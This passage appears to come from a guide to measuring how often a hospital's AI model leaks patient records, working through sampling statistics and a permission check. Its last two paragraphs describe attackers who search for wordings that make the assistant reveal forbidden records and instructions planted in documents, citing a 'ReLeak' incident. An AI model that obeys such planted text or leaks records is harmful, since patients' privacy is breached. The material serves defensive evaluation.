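Checking 3,000 answers at two minutes each takes 100 hours, which a privacy office can manage. Checking 150,000 would take 5,000 hours and require the answers to every question the staff ask in three months.

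The hospital can collect the sample by saving a random 6 per cent of one month's answers and deleting them after the review. Questions that testers make up are less reliable, because people who know how the system works tend to ask tidy questions. Rewording the same questions also adds little. If 3,000 tests are 100 questions reworded 30 times each, and every version of a question leaks or none does, the hospital has made only 100 separate checks and the limit is about 3 per cent.

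Reviewers will also miss some leaks. If they catch 80 per cent, finding no leaks in 3,000 answers puts the upper limit on the leak rate at 3 / (3,000 × 0.8) = 0.125 per cent, or about 62 leaks a month. The hospital can measure the catch rate by adding a few answers with known leaks to the sample.

An average over all staff can hide a problem in a small group. If billing clerks ask 2 per cent of the questions, a sample of 3,000 contains only about 60 of theirs. If none of those 60 answers contains a leak, the upper limit on the clerks' leak rate is still about 5 per cent, or roughly 50 leaks in their 1,000 monthly questions. Since clerks are entitled to see much less than clinicians, the hospital should sample them more heavily and calculate their limit separately. It also has to start a new sample when it changes the model or the filter, because the old answers came from a different system.

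The test plan compares logged chunk numbers with permissions, and the same check can run on every real question. The check has to use a separate copy of the care-team lists, taken directly from the appointment system, or it will repeat any mistake in the filter's copy. It can't detect permissions that were wrong at the source, or a clerk who works out a diagnosis from two permitted facts, so people still need to read a sample of the answers.

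The calculation puts no limit on what a determined attacker can do, because it assumes that future questions will resemble the sampled ones, and an attacker deliberately asks unusual questions. Suppose one wording makes the assistant reveal a forbidden record every time, but only one ordinary question in a million uses it. A random sample of 3,000 questions has a 0.3 per cent chance of including that wording. An attacker who tries different wordings and learns from the replies may find it in an afternoon, and can then use it as often as the system allows.

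Sampling past answers also misses the risk from planted instructions, because the document containing them has not yet arrived. A company that had reviewed 150,000 Copilot answers in the spring of 2026 and found no leaks would still have been exposed to ReLeak that summer. A hospital learns more about its exposure to attacks by recording how many questions and hours a skilled tester needs to obtain the first forbidden record than by sampling answers.
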